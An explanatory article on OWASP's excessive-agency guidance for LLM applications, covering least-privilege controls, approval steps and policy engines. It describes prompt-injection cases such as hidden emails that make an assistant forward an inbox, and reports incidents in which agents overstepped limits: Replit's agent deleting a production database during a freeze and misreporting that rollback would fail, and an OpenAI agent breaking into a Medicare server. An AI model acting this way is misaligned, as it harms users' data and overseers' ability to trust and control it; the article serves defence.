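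The first is a mail tool with no send function. If the model emits a call to send a message, the application has no code to run, so no message is sent.

The second is a read-only access scope. When the user connects her mailbox through OAuth, the application requests only read permission from the email service. The model can still call the send function, but the email service rejects the request.

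With the third, the assistant can write messages, but the user has to review each one and press send. She would see a draft full of private information, addressed to a stranger, and could delete it. This is the only one of the three that suits an assistant meant to write replies. It depends on her reading each draft carefully and on the model being unable to send messages itself. If the model can call the send function directly, an instruction in the prompt to wait for the user is no protection.

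Each control works alone against the attack as OWASP describes it, but they differ when something else goes wrong:

| Control used alone | The model calls the send function | A flaw in the mail tool lets it send | The assistant also has a web tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail tool with no send function | Nothing to run | The message may go out | Data can leave through the web tool |
| Read-only access scope | The email service refuses | The email service refuses | Data can leave through the web tool |
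| User presses send | The message waits for the user | The message may bypass the button | Data can leave through the web tool |

The read-only scope is the strongest control over email because the email service enforces it, so it holds even if the developer's code is wrong. However, it covers only the email service. An attacker could still tell the model to put the private information in a web address and fetch that address, or to put the information in the address of an image in the summary, as in EchoLeak.

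All three controls concern sending, but the assistant may also be able to read too much. Its task is to summarise incoming messages, yet in OWASP's example the attacker makes it scan the whole inbox. If its mail tool could not search and returned only messages that arrived since the last summary, an attacker could steal much less. OAuth scopes are often too coarse to enforce this limit, so the mail tool would usually have to enforce it.

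According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, the 2026 edition recommends checking agents before deployment for what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them blocks the most serious attacks. The mailbox assistant's inbox contains both private data and untrusted messages from strangers, so the developer can remove only outside communication without giving up the task. The check is mainly useful against data theft, because an agent that can delete email can do damage without an outside connection.

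### Ten messages an hour

OWASP also suggests limiting how quickly the mail tool can send. Suppose the user has 2,000 contacts, and a malicious email tells the assistant to send spam to all of them. Without a limit, the assistant could finish before the user notices. With a limit of 10 messages an hour, it would need more than eight days. If the user notices after three hours, 30 contacts will have received the spam.

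But 30 people still received it. Version 0.5 listed rate limiting as a way to prevent excessive agency, whereas the 2025 edition lists it among measures that can limit the damage but will not prevent the problem.

The limit does almost nothing against the theft in the newer version of the example, because the attacker needs only one message to receive the contents of the inbox. To be effective against spam, the limit should count recipients rather than messages, since a single message can be addressed to all 2,000 contacts.

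OWASP also recommends logging and monitoring what the tools and the systems behind them do, and explains that a rate limit gives people more time to notice a problem in those records. The two measures depend on each other. An eight-day delay doesn't help if nobody looks at the log, and if the assistant sends 2,000 messages within a few minutes, the log only helps the user deal with the consequences. An alert when the assistant reaches its limit would be more useful than a log that someone reads once a week.

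### The refund of 100 years' fees

In another example, which OWASP published in version 0.5, a company's customer service assistant can give credits or refunds to customers who complain. This is part of the assistant's job, so the function isn't surplus. The company instructs the model in the system prompt to refund no more than one month's subscription fee, but a malicious customer talks the model into refunding 100 years of fees.

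At an assumed fee of $20 a month, 100 years comes to $24,000. The company has a refund policy, but only as text in the prompt, where the customer's message can compete with it. OWASP's solution is to enforce the limit in the refund API, the part of the payment service that receives refund requests:

```
function refund(customer, amount):
    already_paid = refunds and credits to customer in the last 30 days
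    require amount > 0
    require already_paid + amount <= customer.monthly_fee
    pay(customer, amount)
```

The payment service will now pay at most $20 in any 30 days, whatever the customer gets the model to request. The application should take the customer's identity from the login session, so that the model can't send the refund to someone else.

OWASP does not specify the period over which its one-month limit applies. If the code checked only the size of each refund, the customer could ask for $20 at a time and receive the same $24,000 in 1,200 refunds. The function above therefore adds up earlier payments. It also counts credits, because the assistant in the example can give them too, and a cap on refunds alone would leave credits unlimited.

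This applies complete mediation, the rule that the system carrying out requests must check each one against policy. The 2025 edition tells developers to put authorization in the downstream system rather than let the model decide whether an action is allowed. If the company put the cap in the chatbot's refund tool, a second assistant with its own tool could bypass it by sending the payment service a request for $24,000.

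A refund cap in the payment service has to allow for other callers, such as a manager who may have good reason to refund a whole year after a serious failure. The service therefore has to identify the caller, and apply the one-month limit to the assistant and a higher one to the manager. If both use the same account, the service cannot distinguish them, and the developer has to set a single cap that is either too low for managers or too high for the assistant.

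Developers can write such a rule only if they can state it precisely. "No more than one month's fee" takes a few lines of code, but "refund customers who have a fair complaint" would need a person or a model to judge whether the complaint is fair. Complete mediation limits the harm from a wrong judgement but doesn't improve the judgement itself.

### Acting under the user's own identity

Many applications connect to other systems through one powerful account that serves every user. OWASP gives the example of a tool that should read the current user's documents but connects to the document store with an account that can read everyone's. Only the tool's own code or, worse, the model's choice of which file to request then keeps one employee from seeing another's files.

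OWASP recommends that the tool act in the user's context. For example, an assistant that reads a user's code repository should have the user log in through OAuth and request only the scope it needs. If an employee without access to a colleague's salary review asks for it, or a hidden instruction makes the model request it, the document store denies the request because the tool has only the employee's permissions. This makes the assistant much less useful as a confused deputy.

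Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* applies this to an email assistant. If the tool has a send function but doesn't run in the user's context, an attacker may be able to send messages as any user, not just the one whose inbox contained the malicious email.

Giving the assistant all of the user's rights often gives it more than it needs. If an administrator uses the issue-tracker assistant and it acts with all of her rights, instructions in a bug report could make it delete projects. OWASP therefore asks that the assistant act in the user's context and with minimum privileges, so that it can do only what the user is allowed to do and the task requires. To answer the administrator's question about issue 2, it needs permission only to read that issue.

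Some tasks don't fit this approach. A customer has no right to issue her own refunds, so the refund assistant has to act with the company's authority, and the payment service's rules are the main protection. An agent that runs overnight may have no user at all, so it needs its own account, with permissions for that job alone.

This control also does not protect a user from attacks on her own data. In the mailbox example, the stolen messages belong to the user, and the assistant reads them with her permission.

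### Fewer and narrower tools

OWASP's first recommendation is to give the model only the tools it needs. If an application does not need to fetch web pages, the model should not have a tool that does so. Omitting the tool prevents its misuse and removes a route through which data from other tools could leak.

The remaining tools should be narrow. If a model needs to write its output to a file, OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files over one that runs shell commands, which could also do anything else the shell permits. Google's guide for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, similarly recommends a tool that reads one type of user setting over one that executes any shell command. It also advises developers to request the fewest possible Android permissions. For example, an app shouldn't have permission to send text messages if none of its tools need to.

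A file-writing tool still needs limits on where it writes and what it accepts, as the earlier examples of path traversal and unchecked plugin input show. Narrow tools also take more work, since a developer has to build one for each operation. Coding agents are the hardest case because their users often want them to run arbitrary commands. For these agents, a sandbox is usually more practical than a long list of small tools.

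Removing surplus tools requires knowing that they exist. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* points out that companies cannot set permissions for components they have not listed, and that very few have a reliable inventory of which AI components can act and what they can reach. Mend.io sells software that builds such inventories, but OWASP's own example of a forgotten tool left over from development shows that the difficulty is real.

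### Which actions need approval

In version 0.5, OWASP told developers to have a person approve every action before an application takes it. The 2025 edition limits this to high-impact actions, which is more practical. An assistant that needed approval to read each email would save its user no time, and the user would soon approve requests without reading them.

Developers then have to decide which actions count as high-impact. Android Developers' examples are deleting data, making purchases, sending messages and changing critical settings. Citadelo adds deploying code and changing permissions. Most of these are hard to undo or affect other people. Neither list includes reading, although reading a confidential file can be the first step of a theft. A developer who follows these lists must therefore require approval for any action that sends the data out.

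OWASP says the approval step can be in the downstream system or in the tool. For an application that writes social media posts, it recommends putting the step inside the function that publishes them. Every call to that function then has to wait for approval, including calls the developer did not expect.

People may approve requests too readily. In *The Cure for Excessive Agency Is More Agency*, Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, cites Anthropic data showing that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. He thinks this refutes the use of human approval as a safeguard. The figure alone doesn't establish that, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Judging the safeguard requires knowing how often users refuse harmful requests, which the overall rate doesn't show.

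### Harmful use of access that the task needs

Even an application that follows all of this advice can do harm with the access it has left. With the cap in place, a customer can still invent a complaint and collect $20. If 1,000 customers do the same in a month, the company loses $20,000. The payment service accepts each refund because each is within the policy.

A malicious email can't make a read-only mailbox assistant send anything, but it may make the assistant leave a bank's fraud warning out of a summary or report that a colleague has approved a payment. The user may then act on the false summary, even though the assistant has used only the access it needs.

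Least privilege helps less when an agent's task requires more permissions. Even an agent that can only read one table can leak it, and an agent that pays invoices can pay a false one. The developer of the payment agent can't remove the payment function, so she has to reduce the harm each use can do, for example by limiting the amount, allowing payments only to known suppliers, or delaying payments long enough to cancel them. For deletions, moving records to a bin for 30 days makes most mistakes reversible. Each measure has a drawback. A list of known suppliers, for instance, requires a person to approve every new one.

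OWASP's last recommendation is to sanitise the model's inputs and outputs and to follow OWASP's general standard for secure code. This has less to do with agency than the other recommendations. It may stop some malicious text from reaching the model, but it does not help when the model misunderstands an ordinary request.

### What the 2026 entry adds

The 2026 edition keeps the definition and the three root causes, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and Citadelo reports that the recommended controls changed little. The additions mostly concern where to place the controls.

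Trusted code, rather than the model, should hold the credentials and the ability to change anything, with least privilege for each operation. In the mailbox example, the model would request new messages without ever receiving the email service's access token, and the application's code would attach a read-only token. If the assistant also sent replies, that operation would use a different token. With separate tokens, a flaw in the reading function would not let an attacker send mail, as it could if the whole mail tool shared one set of permissions.

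Privileged calls should also pass through a deterministic policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same request. The engine checks each call's intent and arguments again when it executes, because an agent that works in many steps may change them after the user approves. For example, a user may approve a $20 refund, and a malicious message may later lead the model to increase the amount. If the engine compares the final call with what the user approved, it will refuse the larger refund.

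A call's arguments are easier to check than intent, because a program with fixed rules can't tell what a person meant. It can, however, compare each call with a task recorded in advance, which is a practical substitute. Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* describes a small prototype that does this with two independent checks. The first compares the action with the task the agent received, and the second checks whether company policy lets this user take the action through the agent. If an employee assigns the agent to answer a question about delivery dates and it tries to issue a refund, policy might permit the refund, but the task check should reject it. The protection depends on how narrowly the task is described, because a task such as "Help this customer" would also cover the refund.

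Invicti reports that the entry now refers readers to a second OWASP list for cases where the model is itself an actor. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced that list in December 2025, as agents that plan and act on their own became common. The LLM list covers the model as a component of an application. Excessive agency is close to the boundary between the two lists because a model that can call tools is already acting, and OWASP advises developers to read both. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, to extend its guidance towards enforcing limits while an agent is running.

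Practitioners who spoke to the software security company ReversingLabs disagreed about how much such limits can achieve. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login and authorization software, argued that permissions can be deterministic even though a model is not. He would give an agent credentials that allow access only to what it needs, expire quickly and can be revoked, and would focus less on hardening the model's inputs.

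Maccherone agreed that a system should be built to survive its model being fooled, but he expected companies to respond by adding more and more gates and approval steps. He argued that an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that an agent with too little agency can't find and repair its own security flaws. He would rather detect failures quickly, find their causes and let the system adapt.

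Maccherone's objection is stronger against approval steps than against permissions. A read-only scope works without anyone predicting what the agent will do, because the email service rejects every attempt to send. Feedback comes only after the first failure, which is too late if the agent has already forwarded an inbox. But he has a point about agents that repair live systems, because they can't do that job without broad power to make changes.

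## What incidents and experiments show about limiting agents

Coding agents often have the broad power over live systems that Maccherone wants to preserve. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent used that power to delete a customer's production database, with no attacker involved. This happened during a code freeze, and SFist (2025) reports that the customer, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback would not work, according to Fortune (2025), but Lemkin recovered the data manually.

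In OWASP's terms, the agent had excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. It was working on the development version of the application, yet it could also change the production database. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, not a restriction enforced by code. It is harder to argue that the agent had excessive functionality, because a coding agent often needs to delete and rebuild tables during development.

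Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development and production databases, which he expected to prevent such deletions "categorically", Tom's Hardware reports. This separation would have stopped the deletion whatever the model generated. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with an agent that can't make them.

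Separating an agent from production protects live data only when the agent's task doesn't require changing that data. If a developer asks the agent to add a column to a table of customer records, the agent needs access to production, so an enforced approval or a backup has to protect the data instead.

The agent's explanation that it "panicked" is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, whether or not they match what happened.

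### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events, largely from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Medicare's statistics service. There it found that the server would run commands submitted through its public reporting page without an account or password.

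The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything.

OpenAI says in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that the incident happened during internal training and evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the breach is better evidence about how the company ran its tests than about the products it sells.

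Least privilege normally limits the access that an organisation grants, but nobody had granted the agent access to these files; it got in through a flaw in the Medicare server. OpenAI could have restricted the agent's connection to the internet. If the agent had worked from stored copies of web pages, none of its requests would have reached the server. A list of permitted hosts might not have been enough, since a researcher could reasonably have included a public statistics service.

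Public accounts give more detail about what the agent reached than about the tools it used, so it is hard to tell which functions were unnecessary or whether a narrower tool for reading web pages would have blocked the attack.

Monitoring did not limit the damage either, because it came too late. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Nobody can read every log from billions of runs, so a useful alert would have to be automatic.

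*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the same review found OpenAI's agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and Census Bureau data. OpenAI found that the agents had accessed only public information on the SEC sites. Separately, the research lab Transluce found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website.

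### Misread requests at Anthropic

Smaller accidents can be easier to analyse because both the task and the action are known. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several from the company's internal log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

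In another case, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. A cluster that checked each request against the user's identity would have refused to delete a colleague's job, but it could not have stopped the agent from deleting the wrong job if that job belonged to the user.

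| Incident | What was surplus | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Write access to production; freedom to act during a freeze | Separate databases and credentials |
| Medicare portal | Probably an open internet connection; tools uncertain | Stored copies of web pages |
| Shared code branches | Permission to delete on the shared server | A server that refuses deletions from the agent's account |

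### Removing tools before the agent reads anything

Experiments can repeat the same attack with different controls in place, which nobody can do with a real incident. Many experiments use the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), which simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. It has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. In each attack case, a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, and the researchers record whether the agent follows the instruction and whether the agent still completes the user's task.

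One defence tested in experiments was a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model lists the tools that the user's task requires, and the application removes the rest. For example, an agent asked to summarise emails keeps the tool for reading email but loses the one for sending it. The filter reduced the success rate of attacks on an agent using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, from about 50% to 7.5%.

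The filter did well mainly because many tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack, as with the agent that pays invoices.

The researchers identified other gaps:

- The agent may not know which tools it needs until it has read something.
- If a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, a hidden instruction can tell it to wait for a task that comes with the right tools.
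- An attacker may only want to change the answer, as when a hotel's listing tells the model to always recommend that hotel.

### Checking the arguments of each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addressed the first gap with rules that can change during a task. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive. The Progent program sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any call that matches no rule. A model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

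An SMT solver, a separate program that decides questions of formal logic, compares each proposed rule change with the existing rules. If the new rules allow only what the old ones did, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email, which are to summarize recent Slack messages. One of those messages contains an attack.

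| What the agent learns | Proposed change to the rules | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants a summary posted on Slack | Allow reading recent email and posting on Slack | Yes |
| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | No |
| A hidden instruction to forward the inbox | Allow sending email, if the model is fooled | Yes, and the approver can refuse |

This request would be difficult for a tool filter because the user never mentions Slack. Progent can add Slack and still restrict whom the agent may write to.

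With GPT-4o, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the researchers removed these failures by writing rules by hand.

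For these figures, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The approval step therefore gave no protection, and the results depend on the model that writes the rules usually not being fooled. When Progent refused all expansions, attack success was slightly lower, but an agent in that setting could not finish Alice's task. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few expansions to read.

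CaMeL, another system from the same period, separates outside text from the agent's decisions more strictly. According to Shi and colleagues, it plans the steps of a task from the user's trusted request, so text the agent reads later cannot change them. They note that this requires changes inside the agent and makes it somewhat less useful. The loss of usefulness is probably because some tasks, such as the one in Alice's email, get their steps from outside text, which CaMeL does not allow to change the plan.

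### Results from 2026

Some newer models resist the standard attacks on their own. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a study of a gateway that authorizes each tool call, tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 task-attack pairs per condition. No attack succeeded, even without a defence. The gateway still blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but its strict list of permitted payees also blocked a legitimate payment to someone new. With the gateway in place, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%.

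In this test, the gateway had a drawback and no measurable benefit. This doesn't show that the gateway is useless, because the test used a known attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes software that generates new attacks instead of reusing a fixed set. The fixed attack succeeded in under 10% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence, and in none after the researchers added PIGuard, a detector of hostile text. The generated attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in banking.

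PIGuard also reduced the share of tasks that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed with no attack under way, from 89.5% to 54.4%. A detector has to classify every piece of text the agent reads, so its mistakes can disrupt tasks that involve no dangerous action.

Other models remained easy to manipulate. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports tests of four models in two agent designs, with 500 attacks on each combination. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when the agent chose each step as it went, and 79.05% when it made a plan first. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they followed complex instructions better. *AgentDojo* reported the same pattern in 2024, but the resistant models in *aiAuthZ* suggest that training can reverse it.

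Hand-written rules have performed well on the standard benchmark. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares Progent with a newer system, APC, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. No attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, the agent completed about 59% of banking tasks and 87 to 88% of office tasks with both systems, so the type of task affected usefulness much more than the choice of system.

The methods in the studies so far allow or block calls while the agent works, but a developer can also work out a role's permissions beforehand. *PRISM* (2026) proposes hiding some of an agent's tools, checking whether it still succeeds, and using the results to train a model that estimates which tools each role needs. Records of past use are a poorer guide, since an agent may often call a tool it doesn't need, and a new agent has no records.

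PRISM cut the permissions per role by 78.3% and reduced the damage an agent could do to 15.9% of what full access allowed. The agents completed 78.2% of their tasks, and some of the failures may have been unrelated to missing tools.

How much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness depends mostly on how much of the task the developer can know in advance. For instance, limiting an agent to a list of known suppliers has almost no effect on its usefulness until a new supplier sends an invoice.

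### How often people catch a dangerous request

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an Anthropic study that directly tested whether people notice harmful permission prompts, which the 93% approval rate for Claude Code could not show. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

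Frequent approval prompts appear to weaken review. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could explain part of the drop, but either would also affect a developer at work.

The study probably understates how careful people are with their own systems, because a wrong approval in the test environment could not damage anything the testers owned. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, a real developer would have to be several times more attentive than these testers to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

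Behaviour outside the study supports the same conclusion. Users now approve 97% of prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that automatically approve some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program to run, which is almost the same as allowing every command.

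The automated check, called auto mode, uses a second model to review actions that could do harm. It blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

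### Asking only about actions that matter

These findings support OWASP's 2025 advice to require approval only for high-impact actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a week and ten of them delete something, asking about only those ten leaves the user time to read each request. Users also seem to review some requests properly. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern a plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users read plans.

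Showing fewer prompts is unlikely to be enough by itself, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. None of these studies tested prompts that appear only a few times a week, so their benefit is unknown. Until someone measures it, a developer should assume that users will approve some of the ten deletions by mistake, and keep the deleted records recoverable.

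Choosing the important actions also takes judgement. A fixed list of dangerous commands would treat uploading code to the team's private repository the same as uploading it to a public one, though the first is routine and the second is a leak. Anthropic therefore changed auto mode to check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs.

A stronger barrier than an approval prompt may be better for the worst actions. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside service. To send them, a user has to leave the mode or run the command personally, which is much harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with its study if an engineer who is responsible for a system and sees few such requests reads them more carefully than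 a paid tester.

### From benchmarks to working systems

Benchmark tasks are often clearer than real requests, and clarity affects the results. *AutoDojo* sorted its banking tasks by how much the user left to the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded in 13.9% of cases when the user specified everything, 23.2% for tasks in between, and 66.7% when the user left the action open. A request such as "clean up old branches" is closer to the open tasks. Such a request also makes a system like Progent less restrictive, since its first rules can be only as narrow as the request.

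Progent's rules suit tools with names and typed arguments, such as a payment function with an amount and a payee. An agent that operates a computer by clicking on the screen may have only one tool, whose arguments are screen positions, so a rule can't easily distinguish a click on "Save" from a click on "Delete everything". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) makes the same point about agents that use browsers and phones, and adds that agents typically have access to all their tools even when the current task doesn't need them.

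Measuring only attack success and completed tasks also leaves out much of what a company would want to know before adopting a control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege in agents. It recommends also counting wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users. Progent's 6% is one of the few published figures about that burden, but it is a share of rule changes, and a company would need the number of approvals per working day.

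The largest gap is that almost all of these experiments measure attacks, whereas Replit's agent, the Medicare agent and Anthropic's branch-deleting agent acted without being attacked. A fixed rule against deletions in production works with or without an attack. But a model that writes rules from the user's request could misread "clean up old branches" as Anthropic's agent did, and allow the deletion.

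Anthropic's early evaluation of auto mode is one of the few published measurements of such accidents. It tested the mode's check on agent actions with 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine, and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the code's history.

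## How the 2025 edition redrew the entries

OWASP released the 2025 edition in November 2024. It renamed insecure output handling to improper output handling and moved it from second place to fifth, while excessive agency rose from eighth to sixth. OWASP also removed insecure plugin design from the list.

### What changed in the text

In its announcement, OWASP wrote that it had expanded excessive agency because agents can give a model more autonomy. The announcement did not mention output handling, although that entry grew much more:

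| | Output handling, version 1.1 | Output handling, 2025 | Excessive agency, version 1.1 | Excessive agency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Examples | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Preventions | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Attack scenarios | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The 2025 edition renamed the output handling entry but kept its definition. OWASP added SQL queries, file paths and email templates to the shell and browser examples from *LLM02*. The new preventive measures are encoding suited to the destination, parameterized queries, a content security policy, and logging and monitoring. Developers could have worked out most of these from the old advice to validate and encode output, but the new text names techniques they can look up.

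Logging fits poorly among the preventions because it can reveal an attack only after the browser has run the script. OWASP's entry on excessive agency lists logging among the measures that only limit the damage.

One of the new scenarios makes the definition less clear because the harm comes from a person believing the model rather than from a program accepting its output unchecked. A model writing code for a software company invents a package name, and a developer who looks for that package may download malware. OWASP's remedy is to review the code and verify the packages. In version 1.1, OWASP had used almost the same scenario for overreliance.

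In the 2025 entry on excessive agency, OWASP describes the dangerous output as "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated" and adds compromised peer agents to the causes. Suppose a second agent sorts incoming bug reports and passes the urgent ones to the issue-tracker assistant. A hidden instruction in a report could make the sorting agent tell the assistant to delete other issues. None of the entry's preventions deals specifically with peer agents, but an assistant without a delete function can't carry out the instruction, wherever it comes from.

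The 2025 edition gave complete mediation its own heading, but version 1.1 already included the advice in almost the same words. The 2025 edition made a more substantial change by narrowing human approval from all actions to high-impact ones.

OWASP also replaced "plugin" with "extension" in most places, explaining that vendors variously call these components tools, skills or plugins.

The 2025 edition renamed "Insecure Output Handling" to "Improper Output Handling" because the organisers had asked for entry names without words such as "insecure". They made the request in OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), a page on the project's wiki dated 27 September, where they also called some entry names "nonsensical". They may have thought "insecure" redundant in a list of vulnerabilities. The same objection applies to "improper", but the project was using it by mid-October.

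### How members chose the entries

The work began with a survey that drew more than 100 responses, and respondents were particularly concerned about data privacy. Mello reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0* that Wilson said "everything is on the table", including how the project classified and ranked the risks. Wilson also wanted to use vulnerability records, as OWASP does for its other lists, but found that some of the standard descriptions fit LLM risks poorly.

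Members proposed new entries between 15 May and 15 June 2024, and OWASP opened voting on 34 candidates the next day. In its July newsletter, OWASP (2024) reported that agents were rising in importance. Two candidates, Vulnerable Autonomous Agents and Agent Autonomy Escalation, concerned agents directly. The newsletter's editor noted that agents "inherently relate" to excessive agency. Neither candidate became a separate entry, so the group probably added some of this material to the existing Excessive Agency entry.

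Members chose their top ten from 12 candidates in a final vote that closed on 15 October (OWASP, 2024). In an interview for ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, project member Sandy Dunn called the process "very democratic" and said the group tried to use data as well as opinions. The 2025 ranks still relied heavily on members' judgement, as the 2023 ranks had.

### Why the ranks moved

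OWASP gave no reason for output handling's fall in its announcement or introduction. Sensitive information disclosure, supply chain, and data and model poisoning all overtook it. Poisoning also fell, from third to fourth, but by less than output handling. Wilson explained the other two moves in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. He said repeated incidents had exposed sensitive information through model outputs or compromised systems. He also said supply-chain risks had been mostly theoretical in 2023, but there had since been real cases of poisoned models and datasets.

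Output handling therefore seems to have dropped in the ranking because members worried more about other risks. Some of the concern may also have moved between entries, because a leak through a Markdown image both discloses sensitive information and is a failure of output handling.

In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*, a commentary published by the security company HackerOne, Manjesh S. attributes the rise of sensitive information disclosure to companies connecting models to databases, issue trackers and files without adequate risk assessments. This is plausible, but it is not OWASP's stated reason, and the commentary does not explain the fall of output handling either.

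Excessive agency rose from eighth place in 2023 to sixth in 2025 because two entries that had ranked above it no longer did. OWASP dropped insecure plugin design and broadened model denial of service into unbounded consumption, which came tenth. The other five entries stayed above excessive agency, so its rise is less significant than it looks.

In their introduction to the list, the project leads explained that they had expanded the Excessive Agency entry because models were increasingly acting as agents or working with plugins, so unchecked permissions could lead to risky actions (OWASP, 2024). They called the entry "more critical than ever", although members still ranked it below output handling.

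### Where the plugin entry went

On the September wiki page, the organisers marked Insecure Plugin Design "DEPRECATE" next to the name John S., without giving a reason. John S. is probably John Sotiropoulos, who had proposed a plugin entry in 2023 and was helping to lead the project's discussion of agents. In October the newsletter's editor listed plugin design as one of the risks that the new edition would re-emphasize, but the editor was relying on an informal comparison and joked that an AI must have written it.

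Dunn said that OWASP had merged the insecure plugin design entry into the supply chain entry. Manjesh S. also places it there, while the training company Secure Code Warrior says OWASP removed it.

Dunn's account is the closest to an official explanation, but it doesn't match the texts well. *LLM07*, OWASP's 2023 plugin entry, states that it covers creating plugins and leaves the use of third-party plugins to the supply chain entry. Supply chain advice can help a developer decide whether to install somebody else's weather plugin, but it doesn't include guidance for the plugin's author, such as accepting a city name instead of a web address.

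Rich Harang, a security specialist who contributed to the previous edition, summarised the 2025 supply chain entry in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (2025). He listed risks from software, models and data, along with legal risks, but did not mention plugin design.

Most of the plugin entry's advice has a closer match elsewhere in the 2025 edition:

| Part of the 2023 plugin entry | Closest match in the 2025 edition | Clear successor? |
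|---|---|---|
| General input checks | Improper output handling: validate what the model sends to backend functions | Yes |
| Type and range checks on each parameter | Prompt injection: check the format of output in ordinary code | Partly; no range checks |
| No raw SQL from the model | Improper output handling: parameterized queries | Partly; the model may still write the statement |
| Access control: few functions and least privilege | Excessive agency: minimal functions and permissions | Yes |
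| Access control: OAuth identities | Excessive agency: act in the user's context | Yes |
| Access control: API keys that identify the plugin route | Prompt injection: separate API tokens for the application | Partly |
| Manual confirmation of sensitive plugins' actions | Excessive agency: approval of high-impact actions | Yes, but narrower |
| Security testing of the plugin | Excessive agency: the same kinds of tests | Yes |
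| Authorization between plugins | None | No clear successor |

OWASP lost little by deleting the general advice on access control, because the excessive agency entry had contained similar advice since 2023. OWASP moved the recommendations on security testing into that entry's eighth prevention measure.

The loss of authorization between plugins is more serious. In 2023, OWASP warned about plugins that treat everything they receive as written by the user. In the 2025 edition, OWASP recognises that a compromised extension can inject instructions that affect later calls, but it does not advise developers in the entries on output handling and excessive agency to track whose text led to a call.

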